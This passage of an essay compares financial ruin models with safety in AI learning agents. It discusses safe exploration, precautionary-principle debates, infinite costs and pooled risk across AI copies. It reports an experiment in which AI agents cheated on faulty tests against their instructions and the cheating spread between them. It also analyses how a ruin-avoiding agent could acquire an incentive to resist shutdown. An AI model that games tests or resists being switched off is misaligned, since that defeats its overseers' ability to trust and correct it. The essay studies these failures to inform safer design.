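*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps the agent within states that it has established as safe from its observations, and adds a state only when evidence from nearby states is strong enough. Exploration ends after a limited number of steps, and the final policy is close to the best one that stays within the safe states. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from existing policies and meets its safety constraint throughout learning, with sublinear regret.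 But it learns over repeated episodes, which is an easier setting than a single life.

### Reserves, stakes and safe arms

In these methods, the total risk that the designers are willing to accept is the closest thing to a reserve. If they allow 1 percent, the agent can take about 100 actions with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each. Unlike an insurer's reserve, which premiums refill, this allowance can only shrink. The agent also can't check how much is left, because a round it survived looks the same whether the risk was zero or one in ten.

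A small stake corresponds to a small step away from familiar situations, as in the mentor algorithm's threshold or the trusted region of Liaw and Plaut. A gambler with divisible money can make any bet small, but an agent can take small risks only if danger increases gradually. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray, which probably means much the same at 3 millimeters as at 3.1. If the cancer risk jumped at exactly 3 millimeters, the agent would need to describe the two spots in a way that made them very different.

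Declining to act, staying in certified states and handing control to a mentor all serve as safe arms. Only the mentor has no counterpart in the gambling and insurance models, because asking the mentor is safe and also teaches the agent how to act in dangerous situations. A gambler who sits out a round learns nothing about how to bet, and insurers have data on large claims only because someone suffered the losses.

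The mentor algorithms do not use survivable losses, although gamblers learn most of what they know from them. Plaut and colleagues would like to add such losses because they can lead to more caution, just as people are usually more careful about food after a bad case of food poisoning.

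## Where the comparison with financial ruin fails

The best-known attempt to apply the mathematics of ruin beyond money concerns genetically modified (GM) crops. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that anyone who survives one small risk of ruin has the same reason to take another, and that a long series of such risks makes ruin almost certain. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of global ruin as if that ruin were inevitable, and that anyone proposing an action that might cause it should have to show with near-certainty that the action is safe. They therefore call for severe limits on GM crops.

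The argument that repeated risks eventually lead to ruin fails if the risks shrink fast enough for their total to stay small, as they must for a cautious learning agent. A society or a learning agent also differs from a gambler. Some of the differences are reasons for more caution than the gambling models imply, while others make it impossible to follow a rule that puts avoiding ruin above everything else.

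### Barriers that nobody can see

A gambler can count their remaining money and bet less when it runs low. Many dangers outside finance have no similar measure of how close ruin is. Taleb and colleagues point out that waiting for evidence fails in these cases, because the first clear evidence may come only when ruin happens.

Suppose a factory releases waste into a lake that will die at some unknown level of pollution. The level has reached 50 units without visible harm. A pessimistic biologist thinks the fatal level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 100. An optimistic one thinks the chance that the lake can tolerate more than $x$ units is $50/x$. Both put the risk that the next unit kills the lake at about 2 percent. If the lake is still healthy at 90 units, the pessimist puts that risk at 10 percent and the optimist at about 1 percent. The 40 extra units without harm favor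 the optimist by less than three to one, so the factory has learned little about whether to stop.

Financial barriers can be hidden too. LTCM's partners knew how much capital they had, but not how large a loss would turn the banks they traded with against them. Still, they could watch their capital shrink, while the factory's operators see a healthy lake until it collapses.

Taleb and colleagues think that policymakers don't need to know where the barrier is, only whether harm could spread through the whole system, and that probability theory matters more than biology for judging this. They compare consulting a biologist about this risk to consulting a carpenter about the odds at roulette because carpenters build the wheels. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) liked this comparison and was generally sympathetic, but he distrusts arguments about the burden of proof and did not take a side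 on GM crops.

The feared scenario is that modified genes make one crop so attractive that the whole world plants it, and then a disease wipes it out. The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, objects that this scenario ignores biological constraints. A blog post, *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), calls the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute and biologically naive. The critics have the better case on this point. A probabilist can ignore the carpenter who built a roulette wheel only because someone has already checked that the wheel is fair. Similarly, the ruin formulas can't determine whether a gene can spread through the world's food supply, because that depends on plant biology.

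### Acts that cannot be made smaller

A Kelly bettor who is worried about losses can stake less, which lowers the chance of a large loss much faster than it lowers growth.

Some actions, such as releasing a self-replicating organism, can't be made smaller, so an agent can only take them less often. Taking such an action a quarter as often gives a quarter of the benefit and about a quarter of the risk, so the agent loses the advantage of smaller bets, which reduce risk by a larger proportion than they reduce growth.

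Taleb and colleagues use this difference to treat nuclear power more leniently than GM crops. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power on a small scale because the harm from a few reactors, though potentially great, would be local. They think a GM crop poses a global risk even in small amounts because it can spread by itself. They add that harm usually grows faster than the dose. For example, a fall from 10 meters injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from 1 meter. They therefore recommend spreading pollution over many unrelated substances, so that a mistake about any one of them does limited damage.

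This advice works for doses but not for dangers that can't be divided. If ten different organisms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading disastrously, releasing all ten raises the total risk to about 1 percent.

Barriers can sometimes make an indivisible act divisible. A field trial of an organism on a remote island puts one island at risk instead of a continent. Taleb and colleagues favor boundaries of this kind. But the smaller trial may miss harms that appear only when the organism meets species that don't live on the island.

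### Losses that fall on other people

A bankrupt gambler usually loses no more than the stake. When losses exceed the stake, somebody else pays, as when Niederhoffer's fund ended 20 million dollars in debt. In a catastrophe, nearly all of the loss falls on people other than the one who took the risk. Taleb and colleagues accept that risking everything one owns is mostly a matter of personal preference, but they hold policymakers responsible for avoiding catastrophic harm to society as a whole.

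Kelly's rule protects only the bettor. Suppose a company worth 10 million dollars puts 1 million into a subsidiary. Each year, the subsidiary earns another million with probability 0.999 and otherwise causes 100 billion dollars of damage. If the victims can claim only the subsidiary's assets, the parent company risks only a tenth of its wealth. The expected logarithm of its wealth rises by about 0.095, so the investment passes Kelly's test. The expected damage to everyone else is 100 million dollars a year, a hundred times the profit.

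If the parent company had to pay for the damage itself, it would face bankruptcy, and a strict Kelly bettor would refuse the bet. But the company could still pay only a ten-thousandth of the bill. The AI assistant in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model had the same limit. A safety budget therefore has to count harm to other people, including harm the agent could never pay for.

### The trouble with infinite costs

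Taleb and colleagues conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for ruin because the damage lasts forever. The total harm over all future time is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. The growth criterion gives the same result because the logarithm of zero wealth is minus infinity.

In an example from *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025), a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, whose chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20 percent, 1 percent and 1 in 100 million. If a death counts as infinitely bad, all three medicines have an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value gives the doctor no reason to avoid the most dangerous one.

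One response is to deny that the harm is infinite. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, cites the philosopher John Broome, who argues that a finite species on a finite planet can suffer only a finite loss. Other dangers also limit the expected loss. If humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending for some unrelated reason, its expected future is about 1,000 years. A one-in-a-million risk of ending it now is then an expected loss of about nine hours of everyone's life. That loss is serious, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

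Logarithmic utility makes a catastrophe infinitely bad only when the model treats it as a loss of all wealth. Charles Jones (2023) finds that, with logarithmic utility, the gains in consumption that AI might bring can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. For example, suppose extinction scores 0 and life at today's income scores 6. A twentyfold rise in income adds the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3 points, which brings the score to about 9. With a two-in-three chance of survival, the expected score is about 6, so the gamble breaks even.

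In Jones's models, the acceptable risk is much lower for people with a risk aversion of 2, like Samuelson's Harriet. In the simple calculation, no rise in income could add more than 1 point for them, so the acceptable risk would always be below one in seven. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on the choice of utility function, which no experiment with small bets can settle.

Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, find a similar split. At plausible levels of risk aversion, a catastrophe of negligible probability can dominate the evaluation of a project, while at low levels the catastrophe's influence vanishes as its probability goes to zero. They consider both results ethically unacceptable. The second seems easier to accept, because a danger should stop mattering once its probability is close enough to zero.

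### Putting catastrophe first

Another repair is to put avoiding catastrophe first without treating catastrophe as infinitely bad. The agent picks the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and considers other consequences only to break ties. The doctor then correctly chooses the safest medicine.

But exact ties are rare. Smith gives the example of a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. The drive carries a tiny risk of killing someone, so under this rule nobody should ever make it, no matter how many headaches the painkillers would cure.

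The natural response of ignoring risks below some threshold, say 1 in 5 million, gives results that depend on how people describe the danger. If ten pills in a pile of 10 million are poisoned, the chance of picking a poisoned one is 1 in a million, which is above the threshold, but the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, which is below it. Someone who lists the ten pills as separate outcomes could therefore ignore them all. Smith proposes calling a risk negligible when the outcome would be abnormal enough, rather than improbable enough.

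Agents that act very often face a practical version of the same problem. An agent that ignores every risk below 1 in 5 million could take a million actions, each with a risk just under that limit, and have an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Designers can avoid this by limiting the total risk over the agent's whole life, as several of the algorithms for learning without irreversible mistakes do.

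Stefánsson shows that any sharp limit on risk gives tiny changes an enormous effect. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Courts dismissed their lawsuits, and Stefánsson thinks they were right to. But nobody could be absolutely certain that the critics were wrong, so a rule that puts catastrophe first would have forbidden the experiment whatever its benefits. A rule that ignores risks below some threshold could also have forbidden it, if one more dissenting professor had pushed the estimated risk just above the threshold.

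A vague threshold creates a different problem, because it can make a government's preferences circular. Imagine a series of offers, each with slightly more national income and a slightly higher chance of extinction than the one before. No single step seems large enough to turn a negligible risk into a serious one, so the government should prefer each offer to the previous one. But after enough steps the risk is plainly serious, and the government should prefer the first offer to the final one. If it tries to avoid this by ruling out the unclear cases, it may have no permissible option left. Stefánsson grants that the rule may still work well in practice when nobody can estimate the probabilities.

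### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong versions of the principle are paralyzing because inaction also creates risks. A regulator who must avoid every possible serious harm can neither approve a new drug nor withhold it.

Taleb and colleagues reply that their principle covers only global ruin. A person who crosses the road risks one life, and other people may become more careful after an accident. Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new intervention, which may have side effects.

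This answers the objection for everyday risks, but not for cases where both action and inaction could lead to ruin, as with an attempt to deflect an asteroid. The sensible choice is then the option with the lower total risk, and finding it requires estimating the probabilities after all. In *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk (2014) similarly asks how much riskier GM crops are than the alternatives, and endorses the complaint that Taleb's argument resembles an experiment without a control group. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the risk of famine without GM crops as a red herring because they think better policies could prevent hunger. They may be right, but their reply also depends on a claim about the alternatives.

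A learning agent that must never risk a catastrophe needs at least one option that really is safe, such as handing control to a competent mentor. Otherwise the rule forbids every action and the agent is paralyzed.

### Betting the future more than once

The economist Tyler Cowen asked the philosopher William MacAskill about a button that has a 90 percent chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10 percent chance of ending it. Each press raises expected happiness by 80 percent. The world has about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of surviving 200 presses.

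The example troubles supporters of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority, because many of them evaluate actions by expected value. One proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum was to keep expected value for single decisions and use Peters's growth criterion for gambles that compound. Ford found it curious to combine two theories that are incompatible in general, and asked for a positive reason to adopt the growth criterion in ethics at all.

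The growth criterion rejects the button only because it rejects any chance of total loss, however small. Someone who finds 200 presses absurd can say instead that a world with twice the happiness isn't twice as valuable. If that happier world is less than 11 percent more valuable than the present one, even the first press is a mistake. This answer implies that further happy lives count for less once there are many, which a good number of utilitarians refuse to accept.

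### Many copies of one agent

Peters accepts expected value as a guide for a large group that pools its money. A company running thousands of copies of one AI model might seem to be such a group.

For ordinary losses, the average can be a good guide to what will happen if the losses are independent. Suppose a firm sends out 1,000 delivery robots, each with a 1 percent chance of destruction per trip. If the accidents are independent, the firm loses about ten robots on each round of trips and hardly ever more than 20, so it can budget for replacements. If all the robots share a flaw that the same event triggers, the firm loses none in 99 rounds out of 100 and all of them in the other. The average loss is still ten robots per round, but it is then a bad guide to what will happen in any one round.

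The pooling argument fails for a catastrophe that affects everyone, even if the copies are independent. An agent with a 1 in 100,000 daily risk of causing one has a 99.6 percent chance of causing none in a year. For 1,000 independent copies, the chance that none causes one is 2.6 percent. A shared flaw could lower the chance that anything goes wrong, since all the copies would fail on the same day or not at all, but it would leave no working copies to limit the damage.

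Copies of a model can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 AI agents, all running the same model. Each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Over five rounds, it saw the code six neighbors had written in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work.

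Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Neighbors in a network can resemble each other for reasons other than influence, but Vaid also directly varied what agents saw. The cheating rate of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 9 percent when they saw no cheats that the system had accepted to 86 percent when they saw one.

For AI agents, these results weaken the reply about crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues treat one person's fatal mistake as a limited loss because it doesn't cause others to make the same mistake. In Vaid's networks, mistakes often did spread this way, much as LTCM's success drew other traders into the same positions.

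Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. After three rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent where they posted warnings. A developer who runs many agents for safety would therefore do better with several different models and a reliable way to pass on warnings than with more copies of one model.

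### Whose ruin counts

For a gambler, ruin and the end of play are the same event. If designers define catastrophe the same way for a learning agent, the agent must avoid anything that ends its own operation, including being switched off by its operators.

The delivery robot shows how the incentive arises. With a discount factor of 0.95 per trip, its future on the safe route is worth 1,600 points. Being switched off would end those rewards, as would being destroyed by someone in the crowd. If the robot's model includes a 10 percent chance that its owner will switch it off, preventing this is worth up to 160 points, or two deliveries. The robot has this incentive because its rewards would stop, even if it has no fear of death. If the designers treat the robot's end as infinitely bad, a rule they chose for safety gives it an unlimited incentive to resist control.

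The barrier should therefore represent harm in the world. Taleb and colleagues similarly distinguish individuals, who are mortal, from the larger systems that ought to last. On that view, switching off one agent is a small, local loss. It resembles a gambler leaving the table with money in hand, which is not a disaster under any theory of ruin.

If the new definition is too broad, it can again give the agent a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose an agent operates a city's flood gates and its goal is to minimize the chance of a disastrous flood. If it estimates that chance at 1 percent with itself in charge and 3 percent without, being switched off would work against its goal. Designers could count only the harm that the agent's own actions cause, and never count obeying a shutdown order as causing harm. The city would then need flood gates that stay safe when the agent is switched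 off.
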